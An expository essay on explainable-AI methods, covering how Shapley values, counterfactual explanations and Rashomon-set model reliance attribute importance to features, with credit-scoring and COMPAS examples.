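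In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for filling in missing inputs independently of the known ones. Their example is a model that copies its first input and ignores its second, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, with data in which the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. For an input of (1, 1), the output is 1, which is one half above average. Independent filling assigns the whole half to $x_1$. Consistent filling assigns a quarter to each input, because anyone who knows $x_2$ can infer $x_1$. Janzing et al. consider the quarter assigned to $x_2$ a mistake because the model never uses $x_2$.

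Janzing and colleagues' general argument is that the inputs cause the output inside the computer, and the causal relations among the real features outside it are irrelevant. To find the effect of an input, we should therefore set it and leave the others as they were, rather than let them shift to match. They note that Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, endorsed consistent filling in theory but used independent filling as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think independent filling is also correct in theory, and they wanted to stop others from trying to improve the software by bringing it closer to consistent filling.

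Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a model of diabetes progression. The fitted linear model used only 3 of its 10 features, but consistent filling gave the other 7 non-zero attributions. They also show that the method can fail on continuous data. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data set, any one of them identifies the patient, and all ten features get the same attribution. Researchers can avoid this by treating similar values as equal, but then they have to decide how close the values must be.

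The case for consistent filling starts from the unrealistic combinations that independent filling can create, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment. The training data contained nobody like that, so the model's output for such a form is close to arbitrary, yet it is still included in the average. *InstaSHAP* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that baseline and marginal methods overemphasize the model's algebraic structure at the expense of the data's statistical structure. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the consistent version standard and sets aside the independent one, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

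In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think that each side is right for a different use. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs attributions true to the model. The researchers trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending platform LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by independent and by consistent Shapley values, and set the features to their averages one at a time, starting at the top of each ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the independent ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a model that is linear in log-odds the independent Shapley value is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. But it does show that the consistent ranking can lead an applicant to change features that don't affect the model's prediction.

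A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response uses a model only to learn about the disease. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Consistent filling recovered more of the 40 genes than independent filling at each point in the ranking, because it gives some credit to genes that the lasso dropped. They could also spread the credit with independent filling by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which keeps correlated features together. So a researcher who wants to know which features matter in the data may do as well by changing the model as by changing the attribution method.

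The two camps can interpret the same number in opposite ways. Chen and colleagues left body-mass index out of a model of mortality, and consistent filling still gave it importance because it correlates with the other features. They think this can help detect bias, since a model may rely on stand-ins for a sensitive feature, such as race, that its builders removed. Sundararajan and Najmi fear that an auditor who saw a non-zero figure for such a feature would wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Both are right, because the figure can show that race is predictable from the other inputs but not that the model received race as an input. An auditor therefore has to know which of these she is testing for.

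*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third way to fill in the missing features, which is to use the values they would take if someone changed the known ones in the real world. For linear models with two features, the result depends on why the features are correlated. The causal values equal the independent ones if the correlation comes from a common cause, and the consistent ones if the two features influence each other in a cycle. The method seems sensible for someone who wants to change real circumstances and not just the entries on a form, but it requires causal knowledge that a lender may not have.

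### The same attribution for opposite behavior

Even after a baseline and a way of filling in have been chosen, an applicant may misread "income: +10" as meaning that more income would raise the score further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods, this inference can be no better than a guess.

Their theorem concerns methods with two properties. Write $\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j$ for the attribution that a method gives to feature $j$ of case $x$, under model $f$ and baseline distribution $\mu$. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline:

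$$\sum_j \Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone:

$$\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = \Phi(f_j, \mu_j, x_j)$$

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients, a method common for neural networks, adds up the slope of the output along a straight line from the baseline to the case.

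Let $g$ be any behavior that a model might show as feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, and let $\phi$ be any number. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rich enough class of models contains an $f$ that behaves as $g$ within that distance and for which every complete and linear method returns $\phi$. A class is rich enough if it includes simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of moderate size do. The result also requires the baseline to put some weight on values farther than $\delta$ from the case.

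The proof uses a model that depends on feature $j$ alone. Completeness and linearity then leave only one possible attribution, $g(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f(X_j)]$. The first term depends on the model's behavior near the case, but the second depends partly on its behavior far away, where one can raise or lower the function until the average has the required value.

Two invented credit scores, both based only on income, illustrate this. The applicant earns £50,000, and the baseline is someone who earns £100,000. Each score follows a straight line between the listed incomes.

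| Income | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | 40 | 60 |
| £50,000 (the applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| £60,000 | 60 | 40 |
| £100,000 (the baseline) | 40 | 40 |

Both scores give the applicant 50 points and the baseline 40, so any complete method attributes +10 points to her income under either score. A £10,000 raise would take her up to 60 points under score A and down to 40 under score B.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence as a limit on statistical tests. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the case. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all the models where the alternative holds, that she detects it, and the specificity the lowest probability, over all the models where it doesn't hold, that she correctly says so. Then

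$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which she could match by tossing a coin without looking at the model.

These are worst-case results, and real lenders don't choose models to deceive an attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attribution methods could tell, for individual cases, if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They got the true answers by varying the feature and rerunning the model. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behavior near the case sometimes did much better on the tables, though not reliably, but every method was close to chance on the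 images.

The mistake also occurs in published research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which concluded that rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's estimate of survival. In general, a Shapley value close to zero doesn't imply that. Under the product score, an applicant with sufficient income but missed payments has a Shapley value of zero for her payment record when the baseline has neither advantage. A clean record would still raise her score by 50.

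The theorem does not cover linear models, whose attributions do reveal how they behave. It also does not cover questions about a small enough change in one feature, for which the gradient (the slope of the output at the case) gives the correct answer. And anyone who can run the model can avoid the theorem's limits by making the change and looking at the result. For the applicant with missed payments, one run with H set to 1 returns 70.

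Direct queries work for vaguer questions too, at a higher price. To find out whether any change in a feature within a distance $\delta$ moves the output by at least $\varepsilon$, one can try $n$ random values. If the output can't change faster than a rate $L$, Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a test never raises a false alarm and misses a real effect with probability at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

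Enough runs can therefore make the chance of a miss as small as needed. For ten features together, such as ten pixels in the watermark of an X-ray, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the effects of a given size. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so brute force is practical for a specific question about a few inputs but not for a general search.

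A Shapley value can still be a correct way to divide the difference between a case and a baseline, but the theorem shows that we can't use that division to predict what a change would do without knowing more about the model. Most applicants want that prediction, so I think the theorem is a strong reason not to give them SHAP values as advice.

### Features that rank too high or too low

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva use logic to argue against Shapley values. They study Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, so that a computer can check every possible case. They test Shapley values against a definition of relevance that depends on sufficient sets. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the same output, whatever the other inputs are. An input is relevant to a prediction if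 it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any input were removed.

Relevance and Shapley values can conflict, as they do for the applicant with missed payments and sufficient income. Her missed payments guarantee a score of 20, so her payment record is relevant and her income is not. Yet her income had a Shapley value of +6.25 relative to the average applicant.

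*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports a count over all 65,534 functions of four Boolean inputs that don't always give the same output:

| Problem, for at least one input | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value | 65,320 | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero | 7,800 | 11.9% |

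The problems also occur in larger functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with the first and third problems exist for every number of inputs from three up. With four or more inputs, some functions have both problems in the same case, so an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value and a relevant one gets zero.

The percentages overstate how often a user would be misled. A function of four inputs has 16 possible cases, and it counts toward the percentages if even one of them is bad. The survey also gives every Boolean function equal weight, and most of them look nothing like a model fitted to data.

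A defender of Shapley values can also dispute the definition of relevance. Applicants with sufficient income score 45 on average, compared with 32.5 for the whole population, so the applicant's income is a reason to expect a higher score before anyone looks at her record. The +6.25 reflects this, and calling it an error assumes that a feature is relevant only if it helps guarantee the output. One could also keep Shapley's averaging and blame the choice of $v$, the quantity being averaged. If $v$ instead recorded, for example, whether a set of features guarantees the output, her income would get zero.

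These replies seem right to me, but they give up a claim that made Shapley values attractive. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an earlier paper's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. Changing the applicant's income alone would not have altered the score, yet income's contribution is not zero. The claim holds only for a feature that the model doesn't use for any applicant.

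### A score and a decision are different outputs

So far the attributions have been for the score, but the applicant cares about the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show that a feature can be the most important one for a score and have no effect on the decision. Their example has three yes-or-no features, all present, and approves anyone with a score of at least 1:

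$$\text{score} = A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

The score is 22. Against a baseline with no features present, the Shapley values are 6 for $A_1$, 6 for $A_2$ and 10 for $A_3$, so $A_3$ ranks first. But removing $A_3$ leaves a score of 2, which still passes. $A_3$ can't affect any decision under this rule, because it adds points only when $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, and either one is enough for approval.

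One remedy is to compute Shapley values for the decision itself, with approval as 1 and refusal as 0. This gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly drops $A_3$. However, Fernández-Loría and colleagues found two other rules that give the same values for an applicant who has all three features.

| The system approves an applicant who has | Shapley values for the decision | What would reverse the approval |
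|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ or $A_2$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Losing both $A_1$ and $A_2$ |
| $A_1$ and $A_2$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Losing either $A_1$ or $A_2$ |
| Only $A_1$, only $A_2$, or all three | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Losing any one of the three |

In the last row, $A_3$ has a value of zero even though removing it would reverse the decision. It helps in some orders of joining and hurts in others, and these effects cancel out in the average.

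They recommend counterfactual explanations instead. They define one as a set of features that would reverse the decision if all of them changed to chosen replacement values, with every feature needed for the reversal. The right-hand column of the table lists these sets. A decision can have several, and the lists differ between the three rules.

The researchers then compared the two approaches in three business settings, computing SHAP weights mainly for the decision. The first setting used 71,938 loans from Lending Club and a simulated lender that refused anyone whose predicted risk of default was above 23%. For two of the refused applicants, SHAP ranked the same features highest, with the loan amount first. But one refusal had 6 counterfactual explanations and the other had 15, and the only one they shared was that the loan was too large. When the researchers allowed only the second applicant's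 loan amount and income to change, each had a weight of 0.5, and changing either would have got the applicant the loan. When they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, both had to change, but the weights were still 0.5 each.

Counterfactual explanations also depend on a baseline, because it supplies the replacement values. One applicant who was refused a loan had asked for $28,000, about $16,100 more than the average loan, and earned about $9,100 less than the average income. Replacing the loan amount with the average was enough to reverse the refusal. The researchers then replaced each value with the one expected for an approved applicant who was otherwise similar. Compared with those values, the loan was only $123 too large and the income was about $32,600 too low, and low income became the only explanation. They suggest that the overall average suits an investor deciding whether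 to fund the loan, and that the comparison with similar approved applicants suits the applicant.

The second study used the pages that 587,745 Facebook users had liked. A simulated advertiser targeted the 1% of users whom a model rated most likely to be over 50. Among them was a 34-year-old who had liked 64 pages. Exact Shapley values would take too long to compute for so many features, so SHAP estimates them from a random sample of combinations. In five runs on this user, only Paul McCartney's page ranked among the three most important every time. The top three became stable with eight times as many samples, which took 21 seconds instead of 3. A search for counterfactual explanations took a tenth of a second and found that removing either his like for Paul McCartney or his like for Elvis Presley would have kept the advertiser from targeting him. More computing time would reduce the instability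 in SHAP's results, which comes from sampling, but not the disagreements over baselines.

In the third study, a simulated system chose which households a veterans' charity would ask for donations by mail. It used one model to predict whether a household would give and another to predict how much, multiplied the two predictions, and targeted the top 5%. For one targeted household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model of the amount, which suggests that it counted against a mailing. Yet it was part of all six counterfactual explanations found for the decision. This comparison is less fair than the others because it compares SHAP values for one model with explanations of the whole system. But a charity that checked each model separately could easily misjudge the role of past gifts in this way.

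Fernández-Loría and colleagues say that SHAP's designers never meant it to explain decisions, so they don't treat these results as a criticism of it. With their own method, the number of possible explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features, so in a large system someone has to choose which ones to show. They rank the explanations by a preference, such as how easily the applicant could change the features involved.

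### Importance without a reference applicant

Främling would attribute much of this confusion to using influence, which is measured from a baseline, to answer questions about importance, which is how far a feature could move the output. In one of his tests, the model is $0.4x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3 + 0.1x_4$, every input ranges from 0 to 1, and every input in the case is 0.5, the average. All four influences are zero because no input differs from its average, but the importances are still 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The Shapley estimates from standard software varied around zero, and even their signs changed from run to run.

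His method, Contextual Importance and Utility, adds a second figure, which places the present output within the range that the feature can produce:

$$\text{utility of } i = \frac{f(x) - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

Here $\min_i$ and $\max_i$ are the lowest and highest outputs as feature $i$ varies and the rest of the case stays fixed. The applicant with missed payments and sufficient income has a score of 20, and changing her payment record can raise it to 70, which covers the full range of the model. Her record therefore has an importance of 1 and a utility of 0, the worst possible. Her income has an importance of 0, because her score would be the same whatever her income while the missed payments are on her form. The lender can tell her this without choosing another applicant to compare her with.

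Importance in this sense still depends on the case. In a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic, Främling found that class, gender and age were about equally important on average across the passengers, but for an eight-year-old boy, age was almost twice as important as gender.

Varying a feature over its whole range can also create the same unrealistic combinations as independent filling. The measure can also miss features that matter only together. Suppose an applicant has missed payments and insufficient income, and the decision changes only if both do. Each feature alone then has an importance of 0. Främling's definition also covers sets of features, and the two together have an importance of 1, but someone has to think of checking the pair.

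## Comparisons of equally accurate models trained on the same data

So far the lender's model has been one known formula. In practice, a lender fits its model to past data, and the same data can often support several formulas that predict equally well but use different inputs.

Suppose the lender asks applicants to state their income and also collects a payslip. In its past data the two figures always match, perhaps because it threw out every application where they didn't. With income in units of £10,000, these three models give identical scores to everyone in the data:

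| Model | Score | Importance of stated income | Importance of payslip income | Score if stated income is £70,000 and the payslip shows £40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated-income model | 6 × stated | 100% | 0% | 42 |
| Payslip model | 6 × payslip | 0% | 100% | 24 |
| Mixed model | 3 × stated + 3 × payslip | 50% | 50% | 33 |

No test on the past data can distinguish these models. Stated income could count for 100%, 50% or nothing in a model trained on these data, depending on which model training happened to produce. Which one it produced starts to matter when an applicant's two figures differ. If the pass mark is 30, the applicant in the last column gets a loan under the stated-income and mixed models but not under the payslip model.

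Inputs that always match are rare, but many are correlated, meaning their values tend to move together. For instance, older applicants tend to have longer credit histories. How much a model can rely on one such input in place of the other depends on how strong the correlation is and how much accuracy the lender would give up.

### Reliance across all the good models

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give a way to measure it. They start with a single model $f$. Its ordinary error, $e_{\text{orig}}(f)$, is its average error on the cases as they are. Its switched error, $e_{\text{switch}}(f)$, is its average error when each case gets its value for the feature from another case chosen at random.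 Model reliance is the ratio of the two:

$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature does no harm, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles the error. The next step is to collect all the good models into a Rashomon set:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : e_{\text{orig}}(f) - e_{\text{orig}}(f_{\text{ref}}) \le \epsilon\}$$

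Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, such as all linear models, $f_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, and $\epsilon$ is the extra error that the analyst will tolerate. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in this set:

$$MCR_- = \min_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} MR(f), \qquad MCR_+ = \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} MR(f)$$

If the top of the range is low, no good model depends much on the feature, and the lender can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is high, every good model depends on it, so the lender can say before choosing a model that the feature will matter.

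In the income example, suppose applicants repay their income plus unpredictable noise, in units where income and noise each have a variance of 1. Each model, rescaled to predict repayment, then has a mean squared error of 1. Scrambling an input that has the full weight raises this error by an average of 2, which is the average squared difference between two random people's incomes.

| Model | Reliance on stated income | Reliance on payslip income | Reliance on both, scrambled together |
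|---|---|---|---|
| Stated income only | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Payslip income only | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Half of each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Twice stated income minus payslip income | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The last model predicts as well as the others because the two income figures are equal. Larger weights of opposite sign would raise the reliance on a single input further, so it has no upper limit unless the analyst limits the size of the weights. Reliance on the two inputs together is 3 in every row. The lender can therefore promise that its model will rely heavily on income, but not that it will rely on a particular record of it.

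Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which scrambles a feature only among cases that agree on all the other features. In their example, someone predicting promotions from age and wealth might want to know what wealth adds among people of the same age. For the income models, conditional reliance on either stated income or payslip income is 1 in every row, because applicants who match on one also match on the other. Neither input adds anything to the other, but a lender that dropped both would lose all predictive power.

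Now replace the payslip with something that only correlates with income, such as monthly card spending, and suppose that spending has no effect of its own on repayment. A model that uses spending in place of income makes more errors than one that uses income:

| Correlation between spending and income | Extra error from using spending instead of income |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
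| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 2% |
| 1 | 0% |

A lender that tolerates 10% more error than the best model's could end up with a model that ignores income once the correlation between income and spending reaches about 0.95. At a correlation of 0.9, the model must give income some weight, but one with a weight of 0.3 on income and 0.63 on spending has only 9% more error than the best model. At 0.5, every model within the tolerance gives income most of the weight. So a correlation between two inputs doesn't by itself make their importance arbitrary.

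### What outsiders can learn about the COMPAS score

American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program, to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, keeps the model secret. COMPAS does not take race as an explicit input, but critics worry that it relies on stand-ins for race. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, using records from Broward County, Florida. The linear model depended on race, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS must depend on race or on stand-ins for it. Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, object that this doesn't follow, because another model might reproduce the scores just as well without using race.

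Fisher and colleagues used the same public records to ask how much any good model of the scores could rely on race. They included the 3,373 defendants recorded as African-American or Caucasian, and predicted their COMPAS violent recidivism scores, not whether they reoffended. They grouped age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony as "admissible" inputs, and race and sex as "inadmissible" ones. They considered models from a flexible family of smooth functions, using 500 defendants to set up the family and fit a reference model, and the other 2,873 to measure reliance. A model counted as good if its error was at most about 10% above the reference model's.

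| Inputs scrambled | Reliance of the reference model | Range among good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex raises the error of a good model by at most 56%, while scrambling age and criminal record raises it by at least 77%. Every good model in the class therefore depends more on age and criminal record than on race and sex. The margin is small, since the two 95% intervals overlap slightly. The figure of 3.61 is also the highest that any model in the class, good or bad, could reach, so COMPAS might rely on age and criminal record more than that.

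The table is less helpful on the disputed question of whether race matters to the score at all. Some good models don't depend on race or sex, and others depend on them moderately. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play "somewhere between a null role and a modest role".

To apply any of this to COMPAS, they must assume that their class contains at least one good model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured stand-ins for them. They must assume the same for the admissible inputs. This is weaker than assuming that COMPAS belongs to the class, but nobody can confirm it without seeing COMPAS. They tested a similar assumption in simulations where the true relationship was curved and their class contained only straight lines. Their intervals, which were two to four times as wide as conventional ones, remained reliable under moderate curvature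 but failed under stronger curvature. Larger samples generally made the failures worse because the intervals narrowed around a biased answer.

The grouping of the inputs is also open to dispute. Police arrest some groups more than others for the same conduct, particularly for misdemeanours and drug offences, so a prior record can be a stand-in for race, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. A model with a reliance of 1.00 on race may still treat Black and white defendants differently through their records.

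### Which combinations of importance are possible

A range for each feature doesn't show which values can occur together. In the income example, if the weights are positive and add up to 1, a model's reliance on each input can be anything from 1 to 3, but no such model has a reliance of 3 on both. Dong and Rudin's variable importance cloud keeps this information. The cloud is a set of points, one for each good model, whose coordinates are the model's reliance on each feature. Since a cloud for six features has six dimensions, Dong and Rudin draw it two features at a time.

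They also computed clouds for models predicting whether 7,214 Broward County defendants would reoffend within two years. Among good logistic regressions, reliance on race ran from none to about 1.05, and reliance on having a prior record reached about 1.13. When reliance on race was near its maximum, reliance on prior record was between about 1.025 and 1.075, and the models that relied most on prior record relied less on race. A court might want a model that puts little weight on criminal records, perhaps because it distrusts the arrest data. To keep the same accuracy, it might have to accept more weight on race, though it would not face the same trade-off with age.

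The features' order of importance also changed with the class of models. Gender was the least important of the four plotted features for logistic regressions, but it was more important than age for decision trees with at most four features.

In another of their data sets, a general statement does hold up. They used surveys that asked drivers whether they would accept a coupon for a coffee shop under various circumstances:

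| Input | Lowest reliance among good models | Highest reliance among good models |
|---|---|---|
| Never drinks coffee | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| Has no urgent place to go | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| Coffee shop is on the way | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Coupon expires in one day | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Driving with friends | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Male | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Sunny weather | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Across all good logistic regressions on these data, the lowest reliance on whether the driver drinks coffee is higher than the highest reliance on any other input. Coffee drinking is therefore the most important input to every one of these models, and none of them depends on the weather. This includes models that nobody has trained yet, but it holds only for this model class, population and tolerance for error.

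The tolerance matters even when the inputs are unrelated. For linear models with uncorrelated features, scaled to have a variance of 1 along with the outcome, Dong and Rudin's results give the following range for the rise in squared error from scrambling feature $j$:

$$2\rho_j^2 \pm 2\rho_j\sqrt{\epsilon L^*}$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the feature's correlation with the outcome, $L^*$ is the error of the best model, and $\epsilon$ is now the tolerated error as a share of $L^*$. With correlations of 0.4 and 0.5 and a tolerance of 5%, the rise is between 0.18 and 0.46 for the weaker feature and between 0.33 and 0.67 for the stronger one. These ranges overlap, and the order can reverse. The best model has weights of 0.4 and 0.5, but a model with weights of 0.50 and 0.37 has less than 5% more error and relies more on the weaker feature than on the stronger one. This ambiguity disappears as the tolerance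 shrinks to zero, but it remains for two inputs that always match.

Dong and Rudin approximated the set of good logistic regressions by sampling. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to list every good small decision tree. The program first finds the tree with the lowest total of errors and a penalty for each leaf. It then builds trees piece by piece and abandons a partial tree if even a perfect completion would leave it outside the tolerance. For the COMPAS data, one setting gave about $10^{12}$ trees within 15% of the best. Many of these presumably classify defendants in much the same way, so the count alone doesn't measure how much an input's importance varies among them.

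The complete list shows how little an analyst learns by training and comparing a few models. On one test problem, the program found about $10^8$ good trees in 46 seconds, while a standard method for sampling trees found 488 distinct ones in the same time. Most of the trees from the standard methods were not good enough to qualify. Even if a feature matters in every model in a small sample, other equally good models may not use it.

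All these ranges come from one data set, and another sample from the same population can give a different range. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a 124-case data set 500 times, and the number of good models varied from ten to over ten thousand. One variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where 0 means no importance. A researcher would conclude from the first resample that a good model need not rely on the variable, and from the second that every good model does.

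Donnelly and colleagues propose to report a distribution instead of a range. For each resampled data set, they find the share of good models in which variable $j$ has an importance of at most $k$, and they average these shares:

$$RID_j(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of good models in which the importance of } j \text{ is at most } k}{\text{number of good models}}\right]$$

This is more informative than a range, which a single unusual model can stretch. But to draw conclusions about the process that produced the data, they have to assume that models close to that process in accuracy are also close to it in importance. They argue that this is realistic for several classes of models. The assumption fails when two inputs always match. If repayment depends on payslip income, the stated-income model is exactly as accurate as the true process but assigns all the importance to the wrong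 input. Resampling the data doesn't help, because the two figures are equal in every resample.

### Instability on retraining

Most analysts never see a Rashomon set, because they train one model, compute one set of importances and report a ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) defines three properties that such a ranking could have. It is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the higher importance in that model. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order.

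They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the models have the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, some model gives $j$ the higher importance and some other model gives it to $k$. Suppose a ranking had all three qualities. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two features above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because it is stable, it ranks them that way for every model. But at least one model gives $k$ the higher importance, so the ranking is not faithful to that model, which contradicts the assumption.

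The paper is a preprint by self-described independent researchers, and preprints don't require peer review. But the proof is valid and short enough to check by hand. The researchers also checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but nearly all of the conclusion is already in the assumption, because if two models put the features in opposite orders, no single order can match both.

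So the result applies only where the Rashomon property holds. Caraker and colleagues derive the property for features that are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them throughout the data doesn't change how well they predict. Swapping the roles of the two inputs in any model that favours $j$ then gives an equally accurate model that favours $k$. The stated-income and payslip models are related in this way. Caraker and colleagues also claim the property for any positive correlation, but their proof treats the two orders as equally likely, which again requires interchangeable features. It also uses a step whose proof they call informal. The card-spending example shows that the broader claim is wrong as a statement about good models, since at a correlation of 0.5 no model within the 10% tolerance gives spending more weight than income.

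Experiments by Caraker and colleagues themselves support this. In data from Lending Club, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but no pair of correlated features swapped ranks when the model was retrained. Age was about three times as important as credit history, so random variation in training wasn't enough to reverse their order. In a breast cancer data set, a tumour's largest perimeter and largest area each ranked higher about half the time. They have a correlation of 0.98 and are about equally useful for the prediction. Caraker and colleagues conclude from such cases that instability requires both high correlation and similar importance, which is a more modest claim than the one in their title.

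Caraker and colleagues used gradient boosting for most of their experiments. Boosting makes the problem worse because it builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. When two inputs carry the same information, the one that the first tree happens to use gets most of the credit, because the other has little left to add. A random forest builds each tree independently, so the credit evens out over many trees. Caraker and colleagues also derive a formula for boosting, $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which gives the ratio of splits on the favoured input to splits on the other, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.95 it predicts a ratio of about 10, but in their simulations the ratio was about 2 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. They also give a corrected formula for single-split trees.

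#### The survey of 77 data sets

To find out how common instability is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets. On each they trained 20 boosted models with different random seeds, which changed the rows and columns that each tree could use. They found instability in 52 of the data sets, or 68%. But a data set counted as unstable if even one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 came out in the less common order in more than 10% of the models, meaning at least three of the 20.

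Data sets with many features have many chances to meet this standard. The rate was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The survey therefore suggests that most of these data sets contain at least one pair of features whose order an analyst shouldn't report from a single model. It doesn't show that 68% of rankings are wrong, or that the most important feature usually changes. On the breast cancer data, with the training and test data held fixed, 23% of all pairs were unstable.

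The survey may also have missed some instability. Caraker and colleagues estimate the chance of detecting a pair at the 10% threshold as about 60% in one passage and 32% in another, and they regard 68% as a lower bound. When they repeated the analysis on eight of the data sets with different training settings, between 50% and 75% were unstable. The data sets come mainly from a collection for testing machine learning methods and may not resemble a lender's data.

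Both the seed and the training data can make the rankings unstable. The seed has no effect if the training program uses every row and column for every tree, and 50 models retrained this way gave identical rankings. But when Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed and trained each model on a different 80% of the breast cancer data, 45 pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when only the random sampling inside the training program varied. Lenders retrain their models on new data from time to time, so they would see some of this variation even with a fixed seed.

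The effect on individuals could be larger than the effect on overall rankings. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, five types of income, such as salary and bonus, had correlations of 0.7. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants refused, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 retrained models the lender used. American lenders have to give this kind of reason in an adverse action notice. The correlations were built into the simulation, however, and real lenders may group such inputs together, in which case the reason would be "income" every time.

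#### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models and averaging each feature's importance across them. Interchangeable features then receive roughly equal importance, and the analyst reports them as tied. In terms of their theorem, this gives up completeness to gain stability.

It can take many models to get a stable average. The averages for tumour perimeter and area still switched order 45% of the time with 10 models and 30% with 25. They stopped switching at 50, but there were only 50 models in total, so there was only one average of that size to compute. The average also describes what this kind of training tends to produce, and may not match any model in use. If half the models are stated-income models and half are payslip models, the average gives each input 50%, which is wrong for every model.

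### The reply that only one model is in use

A lender could answer that differences between equally accurate models don't matter to its customers, because it uses only one model to decide on their loans. That model's reliance on income is a definite quantity, which the lender can estimate from a sample of applications without considering the rest of the Rashomon set. Fisher and colleagues define model reliance for a single model before extending it to a class of models. Caraker and colleagues also accept that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for whichever model it is given.

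The reply is right about several important questions. A lender with access to the model it uses can check whether race is an input. It can scramble its present applicants' stated incomes and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. It can also rerun the model on one applicant's form with a different income and report the new score. An applicant who wants to know why this model refused her has no reason to care about a model the lender never used.

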